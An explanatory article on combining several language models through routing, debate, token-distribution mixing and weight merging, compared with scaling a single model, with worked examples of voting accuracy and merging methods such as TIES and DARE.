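# Composing multiple language models instead of scaling a single model

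## What composing language models means

Composing language models means combining two or more of them to produce one answer or one new model. A language model is a program that continues text; chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions. Some methods pass text between unchanged models, while others average the models' parameters, the numbers that each model consists of. The result is a composed system, and the models available for combination are its pool. Researchers usually compare a composed system with the best single model, the member of the pool that scores highest alone. Most published experiments use models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and their results may not hold for larger models.

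### How a language model writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. For a given stretch of text it computes one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. That list of probabilities is the token distribution. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" 0.92, "a" 0.03 and the remaining 0.05 to everything else in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, usually by weighted chance, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

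P(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Since every step starts from the text so far, a second model can take over mid-sentence, and some composed systems rely on this.

The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the token distribution. They are stored in large grids arranged in layers, and the model uses all of them in a series of multiplications to produce a single distribution. Training starts from random weights. The training program gives the model real text, compares the predicted distribution with the token that came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at any stage. The architecture, which the developers settle before training, consists of the number of layers, their width and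 how they connect.

### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token in a large body of text. It has learned a lot of information but is bad at answering questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, moved on to the governor of Florida, and ended up on gambling regulations and plant breeders' rights. The Allen Institute for AI trained that base model further to produce Tülu 3 405B, which answered the same prompt in two sentences, naming Bush and giving the dates of his two terms.

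The first step between the two is fine-tuning. Developers continue the next-token training on example instructions paired with good answers to produce a fine-tuned model. After that, or alongside it, they train the model on preferences or rewards to produce an aligned model. In some of this training, a program checks whether an answer is right, as it can in mathematics. The rest is learning from human feedback, which uses preference pairs. Each pair consists of two answers to one prompt, with one marked as better.

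A reward model turns such pairs into a score. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common way to fit it, which assumes that the chance of people preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

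P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means that about 73% of judgements should favour A, and a lead of three points about 95%. Fitting adjusts the reward model until its scores make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to the fine-tuned model it started from. Without the penalty, it could start producing kinds of text that the reward model cannot judge, or produce only a few high-scoring answers.

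This pipeline has many parts, and a poor reward model spoils what comes after it, which is the reason *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives for considering an alternative. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward, one can write down the model that best balances reward against the penalty. They turned that formula round, so that the reward of an answer becomes

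β × log(probability under the model in training / probability under the starting model)

plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the comparison. The number β sets how strong the penalty is. Training then raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on models of up to 6 billion parameters, where it matched or beat the older pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarizing and single-turn dialogue.

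### Adapters, and which models can be added together

Fine-tuning every weight of a 7-billion-parameter model produces a second file of 7 billion numbers. Developers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, which alone stores what fine-tuning changed. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. This product is the same size as the frozen matrix and can be added to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, the thin matrices could be 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096. Together they hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many.

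This kind of addition also works between models under some conditions. Weights combine by position, so the number in row 5, column 9 of one grid is combined with the number in the same place in another. Models with different architectures have grids of different sizes, so many numbers have no counterpart. Even two models with the same architecture may have learned the same thing in different places if each started from its own random weights, and averaging them then mixes unrelated numbers. Models fine-tuned from the same base model mostly avoid this problem because they started with the same numbers and fine-tuning usually changes each number only a little, so a given position still does roughly the same job in all of them. *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software* (Raffel, 2021) reported that merging models fine-tuned from one pre-trained checkpoint transferred knowledge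 between them.

Weight-level methods can still be used on models with different architectures if each model is first distilled, meaning that another model is trained on its outputs. Feng, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this for one experiment in *MoCo*, a software library of 26 methods for combining models. They started with a pool of 16 models with several different designs and trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen-2.5-7B, using the members of the pool as teachers. They then applied the weight-level methods to the copies, which share an architecture but are imitations of the original models.

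### Four levels of exchange

*When One LLM Drools, Multi-LLM Collaboration Rules* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods for combining models by what passes between the models. Its four levels differ in how much access to the models' internals they require.

At the API level, the system chooses which model should respond to each query. The level is named after the interface through which companies sell access to their models. A router sends each query to one model in the pool. A cascade tries a small model first and moves on to a larger one only if the answer looks doubtful. FrugalGPT, an early cascade from 2023, decided this by comparing a trained scorer's rating of the answer to a threshold. Routers and cascades only need to be able to send prompts and read replies, although some cascades also use token probabilities to measure doubt.

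Models composed at the text level take each other's text as input. In multiagent debate, each model first answers alone, then is given the other answers and revises its own. After a few rounds, one model summarizes the outcome. This method also requires only ordinary paid access to the models. People can inspect the intermediate text, but an early mistake can spread from one model to the rest.

The third level combines token distributions before the system picks a token. Suppose one model gives "Paris" 0.6 and "Lyon" 0.4, and another gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaging yields 0.75 and 0.25. Multiplying and rescaling, which favours tokens that are likely under both models, yields about 0.93 and 0.07. A system can also subtract the predictions of a model tuned to write toxic text, which makes toxic output less likely. These methods require the models' logits or probabilities, which companies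 often do not release. The models must also share a vocabulary so that the entries in their distributions match. Du and Kaelbling (2024) point out in *Compositional Generative Modeling* that multiplying distributions one token at a time is not the same as multiplying the probabilities that two models assign to whole texts. A token that is likely under both models may lead only to continuations that are very unlikely under one of them, and an exact calculation would have to add up every possible continuation.

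Weight-level methods produce a new model. The "greedy soup" procedure starts with the best model in the pool, averages in the others one at a time, and keeps each addition only if it improves the score on a validation set, a group of examples kept apart from the final test. Weight-level methods require the full weights of every model, and the architectures must match. Because of these requirements, Feng and colleagues could not run any of MoCo's third- or fourth-level methods on a pool drawn from three model families (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B).

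The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the scheme suggests. In some systems, models take turns writing a single answer. Each writes a fixed number of tokens, called a patch, and then a switcher decides which model continues. MoCo classifies this turn-taking as API-level, while the 2025 paper treats choosing a model for each token as an extreme case of combining distributions.

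Running costs follow from the mechanism. Feng and colleagues estimate in MoCo that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion. With three models of that size, their formulas give these costs for an answer, taking one model alone as 1:

| Level | Method | Relative cost of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Router of the same size as the models | up to 2 |
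| Choosing a model | Cascade in which each step passes on half the queries | 1.75 |
| Passing text | Majority vote over three answers | 3 |
| Passing text | Two rounds of mutual revision | 6 |
| Combining token distributions | Averaging at every token | 3 |
| Combining weights | Any merged model | 1 |

The cascade figure assumes models of equal size, but the method is meant to save compute by trying a small model first instead of always calling the largest one. The router figure overstates the compute routing needs relative to a single model, because a router only has to name a model and seldom writes at length. Debate can take more compute than the table suggests, since each round also adds to the text every model has to read. A merged model takes no more compute to run than any one of its ingredients, but much of the compute may be used earlier. Greedy soup with three models requires five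 passes through the validation set, three to rank the models and two to test the additions.

### One large network, and mixtures of experts

The alternative is to scale a single model by increasing its parameters, training data and computation. These grow together because a larger model needs more text to make use of its size, and both the added size and the added text require more computation. Lambert reports that pretraining alone took 2.8 million hours of processor time for DeepSeek V3, a large Chinese model. Using figures from 2023, Du and Kaelbling estimate that the cost of training triples each year.

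A mixture-of-experts network counts as a single model, although it resembles a composed system. Some of its layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small gate sends each token to a few of them. This saves computation because only part of the network processes each token. Developers normally train the gate and the experts together on the same data. An expert cannot write a sentence by itself, and nobody can evaluate it alone or add it to a pool of models, though the whole network can be a member of one. The distinction depends more on how the network was trained than on its architecture. Some researchers have trained blocks separately on different subjects and then joined them behind a gate, which Feng and colleagues class as weight-level collaboration.

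### Where the idea came from

Machine learning researchers have combined models for decades. In an ensemble, the system averages the predictions of several models trained for the same task, or takes a vote. Geoffrey Hinton's products of experts method, from 2002, multiplies the models' probability distributions instead, and the practice of multiplying language models' token distributions derives from it. These methods were designed for models that one team had trained for one purpose. Combining language models that unrelated teams have trained and published is newer.

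In a December 2021 essay, Colin Raffel proposed that people develop models collaboratively, as they do open source software. The essay became a 2023 opinion article in Communications of the ACM, *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*. Raffel complained that developers release pre-trained models and never update them, whereas thousands of people have repaired and extended the programming language Python. Under his proposal, contributors would submit small changes to a model, such as adapters, and maintainers would test them, merge changes from different contributors, and publish numbered versions. In his hypothetical example, a university releases a small language model, a second institution and a foundation separately train it further at the same time, and the maintainers merge both sets of changes into the next version. Raffel had in mind one shared model that many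 people improve, rather than several models working side by side, but both approaches use merging. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, including Raffel, then built *Git-Theta* (2023), a version control system for model weights based on Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to software.

Du and Kaelbling's 2024 position paper uses probability theory to argue for building large generative systems out of smaller ones. A single model of four variables with ten possible values each has 10,000 combinations to learn. If the first two variables are independent of each other and of the remaining pair, three separate models have only 10, 10 and 100 cases to learn, and multiplying their outputs gives the full probability distribution. The paper's examples come mostly from images, video and robot planning, and it concedes that someone must usually know beforehand which parts are independent. Its short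 passage on language models cites an experiment in which five instances of GPT-3.5 exchanged responses on competition mathematics problems and reached 58.0% accuracy, against 55.0% for the larger GPT-4. Each figure has a margin of nearly three points, so the two results overlap.

The 2025 position paper by Feng and colleagues addressed the same theme for language models alone, arguing that no single model represents the full range of data, skills and people. It grouped routing, debate, joint decoding and merging together as multi-LLM collaboration. Separate research communities had developed these methods with little reference to one another.

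## Deciding whether to combine models, and which ones

Developers usually combine models because every model has gaps that another might fill. How often this works depends on how different the available models are. Running several models usually costs more than running one, and a newer single model may soon close the same gaps.

### The argument that one model is not enough

In their position paper of February 2025, Feng and colleagues argue that any single model underrepresents data, skills and people. Training data goes out of date, contains far more text in major languages than in dialects, and should leave out private and copyrighted documents that some users need. For skills, the paper cites three leaderboards, each led by a different model on 24 November 2024. Google's Gemini was first on Chatbot Arena, which tests how well models follow instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o was first on HELM,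 which puts more weight on question answering and mathematics, and a fine-tuned version of InternLM did best on a set of hard reasoning tasks. As for people, earlier studies had found that models lean towards Western culture and majority opinion. Feng and colleagues add that the teams building the largest models have similar backgrounds, and that most users have no say in their work.

Developers could train the single model further, but Feng and colleagues see a different obstacle for each gap. Retraining a very large model often enough to keep it current is expensive, and private documents do not belong in a model that everybody uses. Developers can put such documents in the prompt instead, but models do not reliably use them. Training on a weak skill can damage other skills, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Companies also have little commercial reason to serve small groups of users.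 Feng and colleagues concede that some future algorithm or architecture might fix these problems within one model. They prefer combining models because it already shows benefits and reuses existing models. In January 2025 they counted 1,261,059 openly available models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

The leaderboards are weak evidence for combining models. They show that no model was best at everything in November 2024, but a user with one kind of task could have picked the model that led on it. A gap in one model also doesn't mean that another model fills it. If every model in a pool was trained on text that contains little of a certain dialect, even a large pool will be bad at that dialect. The case for combining models is much stronger when some of the data is private. A hospital could train a small model on records that it isn't allowed to share, keep that model on its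 own computers, and let it exchange text with a larger general model. Training the general model further can't achieve this. However, Feng and colleagues warn that an outsider might still extract private data from the small model.

### The argument for a single model

Translation, summarization and question answering each had their own methods, models and research communities before general language models took over most of that work. A developer who assembles a pool of specialist models assumes that general models will not take over the rest.

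A single model is also easier to run, with one price, one set of failures to test for, and one supplier to check. Each model added to a pool can break, or someone may have tampered with it, and the MoCo library's creators list malicious models among the problems still to be solved. The position paper acknowledges that industry has made little use of multi-model systems. It suggests that one cause is that many of the methods need extra parts, such as routers, which developers have to train first.

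Single models have also improved a great deal since November 2024. One measure is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model it had verified. The *ARC-AGI-2* page on the aggregator There's AI For That lists OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 85.0% in April 2026. OpenAI reported that score itself, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

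On the same list, the top score passed from Anthropic to Google to OpenAI between 5 February and 5 March 2026. This partly supports Feng and colleagues, because a customer who commits to one company will often have the second- or third-best model. But the simplest remedy is to switch models, and a composed system makes switching harder if its developer has tuned the prompts, the router and the choice of members to outdated models.

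### A three-vendor system and how long it led

A composed system briefly held the highest verified score on ARC-AGI-2. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the program, which collects up to 29 attempts at each puzzle. Some attempts start from the grids written out as text, others start from a slightly distorted picture of them, and the rest require the model to write code that performs the transformation. A judge model then reads all the attempts, including their reasoning, in three runs, and picks a first and a second choice in each run. First choices earn two points and second choices earn one. The program submits the two grids with the most points as the two guesses the rules allow.

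The system scored 72.9% on 120 unpublished puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 54.2% at $15.72, and the ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 52.9% at $1.90.

Models from three companies took part, but 21 of the 29 attempts came from GPT-5.2, with seven from Google's Gemini 3 and one from Claude Opus 4.5. All three judges were GPT-5.2, because a panel with one judge from each company had done worse. Much of the gain may therefore have come from asking GPT-5.2 many times in different ways and choosing well among the results, which doesn't require another company's models. Running all 29 attempts with GPT-5.2 would show how much the other models contributed.

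The system was also hard to operate. In a run on the public puzzles, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded, and the rest hit rate limits, timeouts or server errors. Land thinks similar failures explain why the official run cost about twice as much per puzzle as the public one.

Land submitted the system on 15 December 2025, and ARC Prize announced the result on 3 February 2026. Two days later, according to There's An AI For That, Anthropic reported 69.2% for a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. On 19 February, Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's four-point lead over Land is not conclusive, because ARC Prize had verified Land's score and Google's was self-reported. But in March, OpenAI reported 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Land had noted in the paper that models released after the submission had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and had predicted that a composed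 system's advantage over its best member would probably shrink as models improve.

Composed systems may have since regained the lead. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, lists 97.9% for a system from Confluence Lab and 95.1% for one from Imbue, compared with 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. If those figures are right, building on top of a model can still raise its score, but the builder has to repeat the work with each new generation of models.

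### When a vote beats its members

On the public puzzles, Land's judges solved seven more test grids than a majority vote over the same attempts would have. The difference came from the hardest puzzles, where the most common answer was often wrong. A vote helps only when the models fail on different questions.

Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly, and the system is right when at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, meaning that one model's failure says nothing about whether another will fail, the vote is right this often:

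0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 78.4%

The first term is the chance that all three are right, and the second is the chance that exactly two are. If the models are identical, they succeed and fail together, so the vote stays at 70%. Real models fall between identical and independent. Suppose that all three are right or wrong together on 60% of questions, and that their errors are independent on the other 40%. The vote is then right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4% = 73.4% of the time, a gain of 3.4 points over a single model instead of the 8.4 points that fully independent errors would give.

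| How the errors fall | Vote is right | At least one model is right |
|---|---|---|
| No two models ever fail on the same question | 100% | 100% |
| Independently | 78.4% | 97.3% |
| One shared outcome on 60% of questions | 73.4% | 80.9% |
| Identically | 70% | 70% |
| Always in exactly two models at once | 55% | 100% |

Every model in this table is right 70% of the time, yet the vote's accuracy ranges from 55% to 100%. When every failure affects exactly two models, the vote does worse than any single model, even though at least one model is right on every question. A system that could recognize the right answer would score 100%. Land's judges were meant to do this on puzzles where the correct attempt was in the minority. They can't help when no attempt is correct, as on one published puzzle where all 29 attempts failed.

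Voting can also reduce accuracy when some models are much weaker than others. If one model is right 80% of the time and two others 60%, with independent errors, a majority vote is right 74.4% of the time, which is worse than using the strongest model alone. Feng and colleagues found mixed results in MoCo. With three models fine-tuned on different data, a majority vote reached 62.2% on question answering, against 58.8% for the best single model, but 60.8% on mathematics, against 77.4%. Three general models of 7 to 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with a small gain on question answering and a loss of more than 17 points on mathematics. Such losses could occur because weak models outvote a strong one, or because the program counting the votes treats two ways of writing the same number as different answers.

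### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. They used two public datasets, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions from HELM. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

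Related models agreed more. On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added about 8. Accurate models also agreed more, even across companies, which makes it harder to build a pool of strong models that make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues' regression on the HELM data implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, pick the same wrong option on about 74% of the questions that both get wrong.

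Kim and colleagues' 60% on HELM is how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. In the voting example, 60% is the share of all questions on which the models have the same outcome. The HELM figure doesn't show how often both models fail, which matters more for a vote. Suppose three independent models are each right 70% of the time, and the system breaks three-way ties at random. Exactly one model is right on 18.9% of questions. If the two wrong models pick the same option 33% of the time, the tie-breaks add 4.2 points to the vote's score. At 60%, they add 2.5 points. That difference is under two points, whereas sharing one outcome on 60% of questions lowers the score by five.

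Random picking is also a low baseline, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Sometimes the answer key is wrong, and then two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error. Such questions would make up a larger share of accurate models' apparent errors, which could explain some of their higher agreement.

Kim and colleagues found similar overlap outside examinations. They had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that interview the top quarter of applicants in a model's ranking. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because all the firms were filling the same job and a poor match should rank low everywhere. Even so, the result shows that opinions from different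 models are far from independent.

Shared errors also affect judging. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as an answer key to grade other models, the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. It overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. A system that uses the same model to generate and judge answers, as Land's mostly does, runs this risk. Land accepted the risk because GPT-5.2 was the strongest judge available.

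### Similar answers to open-ended requests

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that a pool of models may not bring real diversity if its members had similar training. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, using requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Open-ended requests, such as those for a slogan or a metaphor, have no single right answer, so the study measured how similar the models' answers were to each other. It used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, to score similarity on a scale where unrelated texts come out near 0.1 and identical ones at 1. The average similarity between two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

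When two answers have a similarity as high as 0.8, some of it comes from responding to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured how similar two answers are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They used answers from 43 of the original study's models and separated the ideas in two ways, by clustering the embeddings and by having a language model label the texts. Pairs with different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lowest average similarities that Jiang and colleagues found between models are therefore about what one would expect from answers that express different ideas.

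Some convergence remains after this correction, with between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scoring above 0.8. When Jiang and colleagues compared repeated answers from the same model, using a sampling method meant to increase variety, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8. Neither study includes a human comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one from paid participants but left the results out because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models. They do not claim to know whether the hivemind exists.

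When choosing a pool, counting ideas is more useful than averaging similarities. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. A river appeared in 80.5% of their answers and in 90.2% of those from the 43 older models. On a request like this, a second model will mostly repeat the first. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people might choose a river just as often.

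Changing the prompt may help more than adding a model. In one reworded prompt, Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to think of the metaphor that most language models would produce and then take a different approach. In another, they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. Among the answers that a labelling model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% across the 12 topics. The number of distinct ideas did not rise reliably, and they did not test whether the new metaphors were any good.

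### How many models, and which

MoCo reports three experiments on the make-up of the pool. All three used small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) that academic groups had released for purposes such as using tools, searching medical literature or handling Chinese culture.

In the first experiment, Feng and colleagues increased the pool from two models to four, eight and 16. Scores on reasoning, question answering and safety tended to rise as the pool grew. Methods that exchange text or combine weights gained more than routers did. They suggest that a larger pool gives a router more candidates but also more ways to choose badly. The experiment doesn't separate the number of models from their quality, because the models were added in one fixed order, and a gain from adding a strong model late would look like an effect of pool size. Most text-level methods also need about eight times as much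 computation per answer with 16 models as with two. The weight-level results come from the distilled copies of these models, not the originals.

The second experiment kept the pool at eight places and changed how many different models filled them: one model repeated eight times, two models four times each, four models twice each, or eight different models. Scores rose with the number of different models. This is better evidence for diversity than the first experiment because the pool size stayed fixed, so extra computation can't explain much of the gain. Even eight copies of one model can disagree, since each picks its tokens partly by chance, so the experiment compares variety from chance with variety from training. As in the first experiment, differences in model quality could also explain the gain. If the model repeated eight times was weaker than the ones that replaced it, scores would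 have risen for that reason alone.

In the third experiment, Feng and colleagues used two methods to choose three models out of eight. One gave Qwen-2.5-7B a description of the task and of each model and asked it to choose. The other ignored the task and chose the three models whose descriptions had embeddings furthest apart. Both methods beat the best single model and the average of five random choices. Both also need accurate descriptions to work. Since there are only 56 ways to choose three models from eight, a developer with a small validation set could test all of them without using descriptions.

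A further test shows how much one member can matter. Feng and colleagues had five models debate, then repeated the debate with each model left out in turn. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score ranged from 72.9% to 87.2% depending on which model was missing. On MMLU-redux, a general knowledge test, the range was only 57.2% to 59.8%. Feng and colleagues call debate mostly robust to such changes, which is fair for general knowledge but hard to accept for mathematics. Across all three datasets they tried, leaving out one particular model always gave the lowest score, and leaving out another always gave the highest. This suggests that some members were better overall. If the models had complementary skills, the most valuable one would probably have changed with the task.

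### An order for the decision

The cheapest questions come first, and a developer can stop as soon as an answer rules out combining models.

1. **Does something rule out a single model?** If part of the data may not leave an organization's own computers, at least one local model has to be in the system. The remaining question is then how it should work with a larger one.
2. **How well does the best current model do alone?** Test the newest available models on examples of the actual task, with more than one wording of the prompt. If one of them is good enough, there is no need for a pool.
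3. **Do other models succeed where that model fails?** Suppose the best model gets 140 of 200 questions right and misses 60. A second model of equal accuracy would get about 42 of those 60 right if its errors were independent, about 17 if the two shared one outcome on 60% of questions, and none if it were a duplicate. If the count is close to zero, look for a different model before looking for a different method.
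4. **Can the system recognize the better answer?** A program can run code or check a calculation. Without such a check the system needs a vote or a judge. A vote requires members of similar strength, and a judge should first prove itself on questions with known answers.
5. **Which methods does the available access allow?** With paid access alone, the choice is between routing, voting and debate.
6. **Which members earn their place?** Start with two or three models of different origin, then remove each in turn and measure again. Leave out any model whose absence does not lower the score on the validation set.
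7. **Does the system beat the best model given the same budget?** The fair opponent is the best single model with as many attempts, and the same way of choosing among them, as the composed system gets.
8. **How long will the advantage last?** Repeat the comparison whenever a stronger single model comes out, and include the work of rebuilding the system in its cost.

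## Merging model weights

Merging combines the weights of several models into one model without further training. Researchers developed the standard methods between 2022 and 2024, mostly on image classifiers and on language models that are small by current standards. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest newer evidence, covering more than 10,000 merges of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

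### The procedure

1. Check that the models fit together. They need the same architecture, the same vocabulary and a common ancestor, meaning a single model that developers fine-tuned to make all of them.
2. Compute each model's task vector by subtracting the ancestor's weights from its own, position by position. If a weight was 0.5120 in the ancestor and is 0.5127 after fine-tuning, the task vector contains 0.0007 at that position.
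3. Combine the task vectors into one and add it to the ancestor's weights.
4. Test the merged model on a validation set for every task it should handle. Include requests that it should refuse, since merging can weaken refusals.

Most methods have one or two settings. Developers repeat the last two steps with different values, or let a search program choose them.

### Averages and sums

Write θ₀ for the ancestor's weights and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the weights of the fine-tuned models. Linear interpolation mixes two models:

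θ = (1 − λ) × θ₁ + λ × θ₂

Setting λ to 0 gives the first model, 1 gives the second, and 0.5 gives the plain average. A uniform soup is the plain average of k models:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_k) / k

The term "model soup" comes from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022). Developers often fine-tune a model many times with different training settings and keep only the best result. Wortsman and colleagues instead combined the results by averaging their weights. They fine-tuned CLIP, an image model, 72 times for ImageNet, a test of recognizing what is in a photograph. The best single model scored 80.38%. The uniform soup, which averages all 72 models, scored slightly less, 79.97%, because a few poor models can make the average worse. The greedy soup, which keeps a model only if it doesn't lower validation accuracy, scored 81.03%. Running the models separately and averaging their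 outputs scored 81.19% but took many times the computation. The greedy soup's lead over the best single model was larger on unusual images such as sketches (50.75% against 47.83%).

All 72 models had learned the same task. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined models that had learned different ones, by adding up their task vectors τ and scaling the sum:

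τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

θ = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_k)

With λ = 1/k, this is the same as the uniform soup. On eight image tasks, a merge of two models kept 98.9% of the specialists' accuracy on average, and a merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The gains on text were smaller. Adding a task vector to a fine-tuned T5, a small language model from Google, raised the average score on four text classification tasks from 78.1 to 78.6. The vector for each task was chosen by searching 427 public models.

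Subtracting a task vector can suppress a behaviour. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

### TIES, with a worked example

Averaging fine-tuned models tends to shrink the weight changes that matter. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traced this to two causes. First, fine-tuning makes many small weight changes that have little effect, and these dilute another model's important change to the same weight. Second, models may change the same weight in opposite directions, so the changes cancel.

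TIES (short for trim, elect sign and merge) addresses these causes in three steps. It first trims each task vector by setting all but the largest changes to zero. Keeping only the largest 20% left scores almost unchanged across eleven fine-tuned models. It then elects the sign with the larger total change at each position. Finally, it averages only the changes with that sign, ignoring zeros, multiplies the result by λ and adds it to the ancestor.

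Suppose λ is 1, trimming keeps the two largest changes in each model, and models A, B and C have the following changes at four weights, in ten-thousandths.

| Weight | A | B | C | Plain average | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 1 | −1 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 7 | 4.3 | 6 |
| Third | −6 | 9 | 5 | 2.7 | 7 |
| Fourth | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.7 | 0 |

Only A changes the first weight substantially. Plain averaging divides that change by three, while TIES trims the other two changes and keeps A's in full. At the third weight, the positive changes total 14 and the negative change is 6, so TIES elects the positive sign and averages 9 and 5 to get an increase of 7. This is close to the changes in B and C, but A's fine-tuning lowered the weight by 6, so the TIES result is further from A's value than the plain average is.

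A larger λ in task arithmetic would correct the part of the difference that is only in size, but no value of λ would change the proportions. Averaging moves the second weight 1.6 times as far as the first, while TIES moves it 0.75 times as far.

In Yadav and colleagues' tests on T5-Large, with settings tuned on a validation set, TIES averaged 76.9 and task arithmetic 73.3. The separate fine-tuned models averaged 88.8, about 12 points more than TIES, and one model trained on all the tasks together scored 88.1. Without a validation set, TIES did worse than task arithmetic on the smaller T5-Base, with 69.7 against 73.2.

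### DARE

DARE (drop and rescale) thins out the task vectors at random before merging them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change δ to zero with probability p and divided the surviving ones by 1 − p. The expected change stays the same:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

With p = 0.9, a change of 3 becomes 0 nine times out of ten and 30 otherwise. Each weight is then badly wrong, but a layer's output adds up thousands of terms, and most of the errors cancel. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses the same argument, the law of large numbers, to explain why the loss hardly changes. Rescaling is essential. When Yu and colleagues dropped 90% of the changes in WizardMath-7B, a mathematics model, the similarity between its internal activations and the original's stayed above 0.95 with rescaling and fell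 to about 0.68 without it.

DARE drops changes so that fewer of them overlap when models are merged. If two models each keep a random tenth of their changes, only about 1% of weights keep a change from both. The remaining changes can then be merged with task arithmetic or TIES. Yu and colleagues merged three 13-billion-parameter models fine-tuned from Llama 2: WizardLM for following instructions, WizardMath, and a programming model. Where a table cell has two numbers, the first is the score without DARE and the second is the score with it.

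| Model | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM alone | 67.2 | 2.2 | 36.6 |
| WizardMath alone | not given | 64.2 | not given |
| Programming model alone | not given | not given | 23.8 |
| WizardLM and WizardMath, task arithmetic | 67.0 / 67.5 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 28.7 / 26.8 |
| WizardLM and WizardMath, TIES | 68.6 / 68.7 | 15.8 / 36.2 | 37.8 / 36.6 |
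| All three, task arithmetic | 69.0 / 69.3 | 58.5 / 56.5 | 18.3 / 23.2 |
| All three, TIES | 65.9 / 72.5 | 62.6 / 58.0 | 22.0 / 29.3 |

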